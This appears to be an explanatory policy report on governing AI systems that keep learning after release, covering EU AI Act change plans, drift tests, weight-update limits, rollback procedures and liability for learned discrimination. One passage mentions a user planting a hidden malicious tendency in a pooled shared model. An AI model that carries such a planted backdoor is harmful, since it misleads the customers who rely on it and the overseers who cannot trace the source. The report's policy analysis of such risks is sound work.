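The exemption in Article 43(4) resembles the FDA's plans, but it often involves less outside scrutiny. For most of the listed purposes, including recruitment, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, so nobody else has to approve the range of changes. A provider could write that its system "adapts to user feedback" and treat every later change as predetermined. The FDA requires specific changes with specific tests, which would be a good standard for interpreting the exemption.

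### Where the comparison with an assessed baseline breaks down

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), works through several difficult cases. In one, a retailer uses a high-risk system to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer might periodically retrain the system on the latest twelve months of applications, which could slightly shift its accuracy for different demographic groups. It might lower the cut-off for the shortlist through the vendor's settings page, changing the system's effects without any new code or data. Or the vendor might replace the underlying general-purpose model with a newer one. Whether each change is substantial depends heavily on what the provider anticipated in the initial assessment, so providers have a strategic choice about how broadly to write it.

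CERRE also considers a hospital that uses four systems from different vendors. System A estimates a patient's risk before surgery. Its rating influences the anaesthetic doses that System B suggests, and how readily System C raises an alarm on the ward afterwards. System D then uses C's estimates to help allocate beds.

Suppose the vendor of System A retrains it on a larger and more recent group of patients, within its approved plan. The new version is more accurate for elderly patients and rates many of them as lower risk. System C waits longer before raising an alarm for patients with lower ratings, and its vendor chose those waiting times using System A's old ratings. The hospital may now get some alarms too late, even though System A has improved and nobody has changed System C. To catch this, the plan for System A would have to include tests of the systems that depend on it, but System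 A's vendor may not know what those systems are.

General-purpose systems present a more basic problem. CERRE points out that they generally have no initial conformity assessment that defines an intended purpose, so there is no assessed purpose to compare a later version with. Under the EU's Code of Practice, providers of the most capable models write the reports covered in the previous section. These provide a baseline for systemic risk, but not for whether a model is fit to rank job applicants, for example.

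If a company gives all its employees a general assistant, its human resources staff might first use it to summarise CVs and later to compare candidates. CERRE finds it unclear when such use would turn the assistant into a high-risk system. Persistent memory would make this even harder to determine, because the assistant could learn which comparisons the staff preferred and become a recruitment tool without anyone deciding to build one. Agents that choose their own steps could also enter a high-risk area without being asked to.

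CERRE wants routine updates to stay outside the substantial modification rules, and suggests a periodic check on whether many small updates have added up to a substantial one. The CERRE members that supported or gave input to the series include Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which would benefit from a light rule for routine updates. The periodic check is still a good idea, because even a plan that compares every version with the original baseline catches slow drift only in the properties it measures.

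A plan becomes easier to write once a general-purpose model has a particular job. The customer-service agent from the previous section could have one like this:

| Part of the plan | Possible content |
|---|---|
| Planned changes | The agent may save notes about products, delivery problems and customers' stated preferences. It may not change its instructions, its tools or its refund limit |
| Protocol | Each month, evaluators give a copy that can't learn 2,300 new prompts. Learning stops unless they can show that harmful answers are below 2% |
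| Impact assessment | The agent might copy past refunds too readily, agree with customers' mistakes or reveal one customer's details to another. The provider explains how it will limit each risk |

With 2,300 prompts, the agent would pass with up to 34 harmful answers. In the earlier drift example, where the rate starts at 1% and rises by a quarter of a percentage point each month, this test has about an 82% chance of stopping the agent at month 3. A single test for a statistically significant rise had a 59% chance. If the rate stays at 1%, this test would stop the agent only about 1% of the time.

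### Limits on how far behaviour can move

Tests only sample a system's behaviour, so a plan could also set technical limits on what learning can do. One option is to limit how far the probabilities of the system's answers may move from the baseline's. In Qiu's notation, P(*d* | *c*) is the probability of output *d* in context *c*. A standard measure of the distance between the later version, P_t, and the baseline, P₀, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

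D = sum over all outputs *d* of P_t(*d* | *c*) × ln[P_t(*d* | *c*) / P₀(*d* | *c*)]

D is zero if each output has the same probability under both versions. For a system with memory, *c* should include only what the user sends, so that D includes the effect of stored notes.

A limit on D also limits how often the system can give any type of bad answer. If the baseline gives harmful answers 1% of the time and D is at most 0.02, the later version can give them at most about 3.6% of the time. Keeping the rate below 2% requires a limit of about 0.004. This guarantee is mathematical and holds no matter how the system learned.

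The limit applies only to the contexts for which the provider has calculated D. If it applies to an average over users, 99% of them could see no change while the other 1% saw harmful answers rise from 1% to about 58%. The measure also doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones, so learning a firm's writing style could use up the whole allowance. A provider would do better to apply the limit only to requests where the system's behaviour should stay the same, such as requests for help with weapons.

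### Certified regions for weight updates

Another approach limits the weights directly. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) shows how to calculate a region around a model's current weights in which every setting meets a stated requirement. The provider can then train the model on any data with any method. If the new weights fall outside the region, the provider moves them back into it.

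The two-weight network from the section on weight updates illustrates this. Its answer to the old question is *a* + *b*, with both weights equal to 1. Suppose any answer between 1.5 and 2.5 is acceptable. Every point in the square where both weights are between 0.75 and 1.25 meets that requirement, so the provider can certify the whole square. But the network needs *a* = 3 to answer the new question correctly, which is outside the square.

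A slanted region that follows the line *a* + *b* = 2 could include the point *a* = 3, *b* = −1, where both answers are correct. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues search for the largest region they can find, using either slanted shapes or boxes. A larger region leaves more room to learn, but this helps only if the added room lies in a useful direction.

The guarantee is that the model's average performance on the specified task won't fall below a chosen level. It assumes that future cases come from the same distribution as the test data, and it holds only with a stated probability because those data are limited. Each new task that the provider wants to protect adds another region that the weights must stay inside, so the room for learning tends to shrink.

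Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues certified accuracy on tasks such as recognising digits, sorting small photographs and classifying hate speech. It would be much harder to write "refuses dangerous requests in any conversation" as a requirement of this kind. The calculation also doesn't cover changes to memory, scaffold or tools.

*In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) offers a different guarantee for models whose developers have compressed each weight to one of 16 values. Suppose a weight is compressed to 0.2, and the neighbouring values are 0.1 and 0.3. Anything between 0.15 and 0.25 rounds to 0.2, so training can move the weight within that interval and rounding will still recover the original value. In the paper's largest experiment, on a model with 27 billion weights, all 24 billion constrained weights rounded back correctly.

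This lets a provider recover the exact file that evaluators assessed, and remove the whole update by subtracting it. It also limits how far each weight can move, but it doesn't limit behaviour in the same way, and Liu and colleagues don't claim that tests of the original release apply to the updated model. In one sequence of six learning tasks, the model's score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, was 8.2 points lower after the first task, although the original file was still recoverable. In another experiment, the researchers moved every weight back inside its interval after training had ruined the model, and the model remained useless.

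The method does suggest a sensible rule for version numbers. Liu and colleagues treat updates within the intervals as minor versions. When the intervals fill up, the provider can round the updated weights to create a new file, which counts as a major version, and start again. A change plan could permit minor versions that pass its tests and require a fresh approval for each major one.

### Keeping some parts fixed

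A plan could allow only certain parts of a system to learn. If a provider trains an adapter on top of a frozen model, deleting the adapter restores the original model exactly. But while the adapter is in use, it can change any answer, including a refusal. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues note that methods that update only some of the weights have no formal guarantee against forgetting.

Separation works better when the frozen part controls an action. Suppose the customer-service agent can request refunds, but an ordinary program makes the payments and rejects any request above $50. Whatever the agent has learned, it can't pay a customer $500 in a single refund unless it can edit the program or find another way to pay. The program would also need a daily limit, or the agent could request ten refunds of $50.

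A plan might also require the system to keep everything it learns in readable text. If the weights are frozen and the system can't store information anywhere else, a person can in principle inspect everything it has learned. That person may still fail to predict how the system will behave, because harmless-looking notes can make it less likely to refuse harmful requests. Reading the notes also takes time. If a firm's fork handles 10 million tokens a day and saves notes a hundredth as long, a person would need about five hours to read one day's notes.

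Some learning that would normally change a model's weights can change its written instructions instead. A developer can show a second model many of the first model's answers, with the reward for each, and ask it to write better instructions for the first. This doesn't yet perform as well as reinforcement learning on the weights, but a plan could require it for the changes that matter most to safety.

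### Records and a tested way back

None of these limits is enough without a record of what changed. For each update, the provider would need to record:

- the time, the previous snapshot and the part of the plan that permits the update
- the new versions of the weights, memory, scaffold and tools, including the agent's permissions
- the sessions, documents or feedback that the system learned from
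- the person or program that approved the update
- the test results, with the versions of the tests and the automatic grader

A hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents, lets an assessor check that a stored version is the one in the record. Notes also need links to the notes they came from. If twenty conversations produced the line "refunds make customers happy", an operator who deletes one of those conversations should be able to find the line and decide whether to keep it.

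Storage is manageable for a single shared model. If the 200-gigabyte example model is updated every five hours, keeping every version would take about 350,000 gigabytes a year. This falls to about 350 gigabytes if only an adapter a thousandth of the model's size changes.

The FDA suggests that manufacturers consider whether they need criteria and a plan for returning devices to a previous version. For a system that keeps learning, the return could follow these steps:

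1. Switch off learning and suspend any risky actions.
2. Restore the weights, memory, scaffold, tools and permissions from the same snapshot.
3. Check the hashes and repeat the baseline tests.
4. Reapply any deletions and safety corrections made since the snapshot.
5. Find and block whatever caused the fault, then switch learning back on.

Restoring everything together matters because parts that the operator leaves in place can preserve the fault. In the *Layered Mutability* experiment, most of the measured drift remained after the researchers restored an agent's original description but kept its memories. The fourth step keeps the restoration from undoing later deletions and corrections. Last month's memory may contain an address that a customer asked the provider to delete last week, or lack a recent correction to dangerous medical advice.

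The provider should practise this procedure on a copy before needing it, and measure how long it takes. OpenAI had a complete earlier version of GPT-4o and still needed about a day to restore it. Returning to the baseline also can't undo what the system has already done, such as issuing refunds, writing faulty code for a customer, or leaving notes that other agents have copied.

### Why weights are harder to correct than memory

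Sometimes a provider needs to remove one item and keep everything the system learned afterwards. If the item is stored in text memory, an operator can delete the note and anything derived from it. But the provider can't simply subtract an item from the weights, because later learning builds on earlier learning.

Suppose a model has one weight, which starts at 0, and each example moves it halfway towards that example's target. Example A has a target of 2 and moves the weight to 1. Example B has a target of 4 and moves it from 1 to 2.5. If the provider later subtracts A's change of 1, the weight falls to 1.5. But if the model had learned only from B, the weight would be 2. Example A also changed how far B moved the weight, and subtracting A's own change doesn't correct for that.

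The exact solution is to return to the snapshot from before A and repeat all the later training without A. For one firm's fork of the example model, repeating 30 days of learning takes about 1.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or around $150 at the price Jack Clark gave. For a large provider that learns from 10¹² tokens a day, repeating 30 days takes 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is more than the EU's threshold for an entire model.

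Even this may not be exact if the model learns from live users. After it learned A, it gave different answers, and users reacted to those answers. Removing A from the training data doesn't show how users would have reacted to a model that had never learned it.

A provider can instead train the model to stop producing the unwanted item. This is much cheaper, but the model may stop answering the obvious question and still use the information when asked in another way. The extra training can also damage other abilities. CERRE lists such "unlearning interventions" among the changes that may alter a high-risk system's risks, so a plan should include tests for removals as well as additions.

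The plan can also reduce the need for removals. The provider could keep personal details in text memory and wait 30 days before training on other material, which would give people time to report mistakes. It could also train a separate adapter for each customer and never merge it into the shared model. When a customer left, the provider could then delete everything the weights had learned from that customer by deleting one file.

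## Who answers for what a system learns in use

Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, asks who should be liable when a model learns through use to discriminate illegally, and leaves the answer open. In the paper's example, a developer trains a model and takes effective precautions against racial discrimination. A software firm then retrains the model as a tool for insurance agents. One agent uses the tool over a long period, and it learns from that use to discriminate illegally against some clients, although the agent never intended this.

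### Who could foresee, detect or prevent the change

The developer knows that further training can weaken a model's precautions, but it may not know that anyone is using the model for insurance. The software firm knows that its customers are insurance agents and that its tool keeps learning. The agent may know only that the tool adapts to its user.

The agent would also struggle to detect the discrimination. Suppose the tool recommends refusing 10% of applicants from the majority and 15% of equally suitable applicants from a minority. An agent with 400 applicants a year, 80 of them from the minority, would need almost six years of records for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. By then the tool would have recommended refusing about 24 more minority applicants than it would have at the majority's rate. If the software firm had access to the agent's fork, it could detect the difference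 in an afternoon by submitting about 700 pairs of invented applications, with each pair differing only in details that suggest the applicant's race.

The firm is also best able to prevent this. It could let the tool learn how an agent likes paperwork done but not whom the agent accepts. The developer could try to build precautions that survive retraining, but nobody knows how to do this reliably. The agent can do little except switch off learning, if the tool allows it.

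In this example, most of the responsibility should probably fall on the software firm. It would shift towards the agent if the agent ignored a warning or deliberately trained the tool to discriminate, and towards the developer if the developer had promised that its precautions would still work after retraining.

According to The Brighter Side's *New legal framework determines who's to blame for a rogue AI*, Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, similarly traces responsibility through five layers of human choice: the system's objective, its training, its deployment, the user's instructions and care after deployment. In his view, a company that can't predict every output still has to answer for known kinds of failure. The layers help identify who contributed to a harm, but not how much each should pay.

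These questions are easier with a frozen model because the company that understands the model best also decides what it can do. Caputo adds that the huge cost of training concentrated frontier AI in a few companies that regulators could keep track of. With continual learning, the developer still has the staff and software to test the model, but its customers' daily work determines what the model learns to do. Wilf-Townsend expects almost all of those customers to know much less about AI than the developer does.

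The designer of the learning process still has some control, even over a fork they never see, because they decide what the system can learn from, how far it can change and whether anyone can undo the change.

### Where the fork runs

A provider's ability to correct a fork depends heavily on whose computers it runs on.

| | Provider's servers | Rented cloud hardware | Customer's own machines |
|---|---|---|---|
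| Who can test the fork | The provider, if its contract allows | The customer | The customer |
| Who can restore an earlier snapshot | The provider | The customer, if it kept one | The customer, if it kept one |
| Who can stop the fork in an emergency | The provider | The customer, or the cloud company by shutting down the hardware | The customer |
| Who else might notice a dangerous change | The provider's monitoring staff | The cloud company, from limited signs | Perhaps nobody |

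A provider can host a customer's fork without knowing what the customer uses it for. CERRE warns that a provider with many customers may find it "difficult, if not impossible" to monitor all their uses. The EU AI Act also doesn't seem to require a company that modifies somebody else's system to tell the original provider.

Dwarkesh worries that when a provider pools what it learns from all its customers, one user might plant a hidden malicious tendency in the shared model. Customers harmed by it could not trace its source, so the provider should answer for the harm.

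A fork on a customer's own machines is harder to deal with. The developer can publish a correction but can't make the customer install it. Three scholars at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center propose sorting AI systems by their risk and by whether someone can answer for them, as medieval English law sorted dogs, foxes and wolves. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, in Harvard Magazine, classes an open model that thousands of developers have copied and modified as a fox, an animal people tolerate but can't easily control. If the insurance agent's fork ran on a computer in the agent's office, it would still have an obvious owner, but the owner wouldn't know how to test it and the people who did wouldn't have access to it.

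Cost may limit how many small businesses end up in this position. According to an estimate Dwarkesh gives, chips run DeepSeek V3 efficiently only when they process more than 2,400 requests at once, and an individual with a private set of weights (a full fork) might use over 100 times as much compute per answer. Full forks would therefore suit large organisations, which can also afford engineers and lawyers. Small adapters and text memories avoid this extra cost because customers who use them can share the same underlying model.

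### Duties on the company

One response is to regulate the developer as an organisation, whatever its models are like. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) makes the best-known case for this. Its sample law covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion, an illustrative figure, on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one.

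Ball and Ramakrishnan want to avoid awkward questions about compute, such as whether running a model counts as training if the model learns in use. A company's annual spending is easier to measure, and it changes more slowly than the technology does.

Regulators can approve drugs one at a time because what a manufacturer does later doesn't usually make a drug more dangerous once it has left the factory. They supervise a bank itself because a failure inside it can make a safe financial product risky overnight. The developer of an AI system that keeps learning is more like a bank than a drug manufacturer, because the system's safety depends on what the developer continues to do.

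Wilf-Townsend doubts that company-level rules will cope with continual learning. If important changes happen after release, rules about how a company develops its models may apply too early to affect them. This is a strong objection to a law that covers only a company's conduct before release. But a company-level law could also cover how the developer lets its models learn, which forks it tests and how quickly it can restore them. Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves say that a widely used system needs continuous monitoring. The objection is therefore much weaker for forks that the developer hosts than for forks it can't reach.

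A spending threshold also leaves out smaller companies that specialise in retraining. Trajectory, the $300 million start-up, almost certainly spends far less than $1 billion a year, and the firm in the insurance example would probably be exempt too. In their June 2026 paper, Goemans and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) acknowledge that company-level rules work poorly for open models and where responsibility is divided, that licences may protect established companies from competition, and that compliance can become a formality. They would use company-level rules as a foundation and add others.

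### Duties on deployers

The deployer, the organisation that uses a system in its own work, knows what the system is for and whom it affects. A hospital using such a system will usually hear about a dangerous recommendation before the developer does. Duties on deployers also apply wherever a separately modified copy of the system runs.

The AI Act can also treat a deployer as a provider. CERRE explains that under Article 25, a third party becomes the provider if it substantially modifies a high-risk system or gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. The original provider must then cooperate with the new one, for example by supplying information and technical access, unless it had clearly ruled out changing its system into a high-risk one.

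Article 25 suits a company that deliberately rebuilds a tool, but it is less clear how it would apply to the insurance agent. If the agent's tool counts as high-risk and learns something from normal use that the software firm hadn't planned for, a court could find that the agent substantially modified it. The small insurance agency would then be responsible for a full conformity assessment.

Ball and Ramakrishnan think rules on users can easily become more burdensome than rules on developers. Their main example is HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators considered until March 2025. It would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that materially affected people's access to jobs or to services such as insurance. An employer might have needed these documents just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement.

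HB 1709 exempted small businesses from the duties on users. This would have spared a small agency from answering technical questions that even AI researchers find hard, but nobody using the tool would have had to check for discrimination.

Goemans and colleagues place some duties on companies that build products on a model, if the product is much more capable than the model alone. In the insurance example, this rule would assign duties to the right company for the wrong reason, because a tool can start to discriminate without becoming more capable. A better test would be whether the company designed or switched on the learning. The insurance agent could then have lighter duties, such as passing on complaints and stopping the tool when told to.

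### Liability after harm

Under liability rules, a company that expects to pay for the harm its system causes has a reason to find the cheapest way of preventing that harm, so lawmakers don't have to predict how the system will learn.

An opinion column in Mint by a partner at the Indian law firm Trilegal would put most of the liability on deployers. It compares AI developers to electricity companies, whose liability ends at the customer's meter. Developers would have to build safeguards that survive continual learning. Once they had, deployers would be strictly liable for any harm, whatever precautions they took.

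The threat of strict liability would certainly make businesses careful about which systems they used. But an AI developer often designs how its model changes after the sale, while an electricity company doesn't design a household's wiring, and its electricity doesn't change according to how the household uses it.

Deployers may also be unable to pay for the harm they cause. If a small clinic's fork has a 1% chance each year of causing $5 million of harm, the expected harm is $50,000 a year, and a $10,000 annual test that would prevent it is worth the money. But if the clinic has only $200,000 to lose, its own expected loss is $2,000 a year, so it saves money by skipping the test. Compulsory insurance could help, though the insurer would need a way to judge the fork's risk.

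The EU puts more of the liability on manufacturers. Its new product liability law, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, applies to software as well as physical goods, and injured people don't have to prove that anyone was careless. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*.

The text published by the Council of the EU requires courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning when they decide whether it is defective. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after release, but not if the defect comes from software or a substantial modification that is still within its control. Control includes being able to supply updates, so a provider that hosts a fork would find it hard to argue that it has none.

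An outsider that substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, becomes liable as a manufacturer. The outsider can avoid liability by proving that the defect is in a part it didn't change. This defence makes sense for a car with a new engine, but much less for a neural network that uses the same weights for many tasks.

A manufacturer might not escape liability by moving forks onto customers' machines and giving up the power to update them. The directive's introduction says that a manufacturer that designs a product able to "develop unexpected behaviour" should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. The design that allowed the behaviour was there at release, even if the behaviour itself is new.

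Where several companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them. Courts can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. This presumption matters for learning systems because records of past updates may be the only way to trace a cause, and the companies usually hold those records.

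However, the directive wouldn't help the clients in Wilf-Townsend's example. It covers death, injury, and damage to property or personal data files, but not discrimination alone. The clients would have to rely on other laws, such as national rules against discrimination. According to *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026), the European Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive but withdrew it in the second half of 2025. Liability also comes too late for the most serious harms, since it applies only after the fact and no company could pay for an epidemic.

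### Oversight through cloud hosts and its cost to privacy

Cloud companies could monitor some forks for danger when the original developer can't reach them. Goemans and colleagues consider having these companies check customers' identities, scan some of their activity for signs of misuse, or look for unusual patterns of computation. These methods could work no matter who built the model, but they wouldn't cover computers that customers own.

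They are also better suited to detecting criminals than drift. A classifier might detect somebody designing a pathogen, but it wouldn't detect drift in the insurance tool, which would still be used for insurance. A cloud company might be able to tell from the pattern of computation that a customer was training a model, but not whether the model was becoming less fair.

Monitoring also exposes innocent customers' logs to staff. Suppose a cloud company hosts 100,000 forks, and ten are helping someone do something dangerous. If a classifier catches all ten but wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others, staff would open the logs of about 110 customers, about 100 of them innocent.

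Goemans and colleagues suggest combining signals. Suppose staff open the logs only if they also see unusual computation, which independently occurs in half of the dangerous forks and 1% of the innocent ones. They would then open about six customers' logs, five of them from dangerous forks, but miss the other five dangerous forks. Goemans and colleagues question whether monitoring on the necessary scale would be legal or commercially viable, even with technology that protects private data during processing.

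Inspecting a fork can be more intrusive than reading a single conversation, because the fork may contain what its user has told it over many months. The insurance agent's fork could hold clients' medical histories and past claims, and sending the developer a copy would disclose them. Checking the agent's real decisions for discrimination would also require recording each client's race.

Tests with invented applicants avoid the second problem. Running them inside the agent's own system and reporting only the totals avoids most of the first. Wilf-Townsend also mentions regulating how developers allow their models to change. If a tool can't learn from decisions to accept or refuse clients, inspectors have less reason to look inside every agent's fork. This would still reduce privacy somewhat at the design stage, when developers study how people use the tool, but much less than permanent monitoring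 would.

### Should lawmakers wait?

Dwarkesh argues against legislating now, partly because of the uncertainty discussed earlier and partly because a law might entrench the assumption that companies train a model and then release it.

California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, relied on a training-compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations. That same month, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan say the bill would almost certainly not have covered it. They also warn that states could answer technical questions about compute differently, so a model might be covered in one state but not another.

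A law doesn't have to say how a system learns. The EU directive refers to "any ability to continue to learn", which covers learning stored in notes, adapters or weights. The EU adopted the directive before any general-purpose frontier model was known to update its weights from ordinary use. A law could also require a named company to know which snapshot is running, stop it from learning and restore an earlier one. These duties would make sense even for a system that learned by a method nobody has invented yet.

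Such general rules give engineers little guidance. They can't work out how many prompts to test from a duty to provide the safety that people are "entitled to expect". Somebody has to fill in the details and revise them. In the United States, the executive branch is considering a self-regulatory organisation for AI, according to Lawfare. All frontier developers would have to follow its rules, which would be subject to oversight by a government supervisor and the courts. It might revise technical rules faster than Congress could, but critics fear that the industry would control it.

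Lawmakers can also make a regime temporary. *Liability for misuse of models*, a post on LessWrong, describes a proposal by Dean Ball in which the government would license private bodies to oversee AI developers. Ball intended it for the transition to advanced AI and expected a different system might be needed later. An expiry date would make it easier to drop an outdated rule, but it would also give companies a reason to delay compliance in the hope that the rule would lapse.

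Waiting also carries risks. Goemans and colleagues argue that if governments do nothing until model-level rules have clearly failed, they will have no alternative ready. The EU's product liability reform began in 2022 and takes effect in December 2026. If lawmakers started a reform only once learning systems were in wide use, and it took as long, people would go without its protection for about four years.

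Voluntary commitments may not fill the gap. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, says that the three leading developers have each weakened or worked around their own safety commitments in the past two years, and that no external standard prevented them from doing so.

Dwarkesh's own predictions add to the case against waiting. He expects customers to become dependent on systems that have spent months learning their business, because changing provider would mean starting again with an untrained system. Those customers would have a strong reason to oppose a new rule that forced them to restore an old snapshot. They would find the rule easier to accept if they had known about it when they started.

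Acting early matters most for forks that run on customers' own machines. Once a law requires tests and a way to restore earlier versions, a provider can add them to the forks it hosts, but it may never be able to add them to copies it has already handed over.
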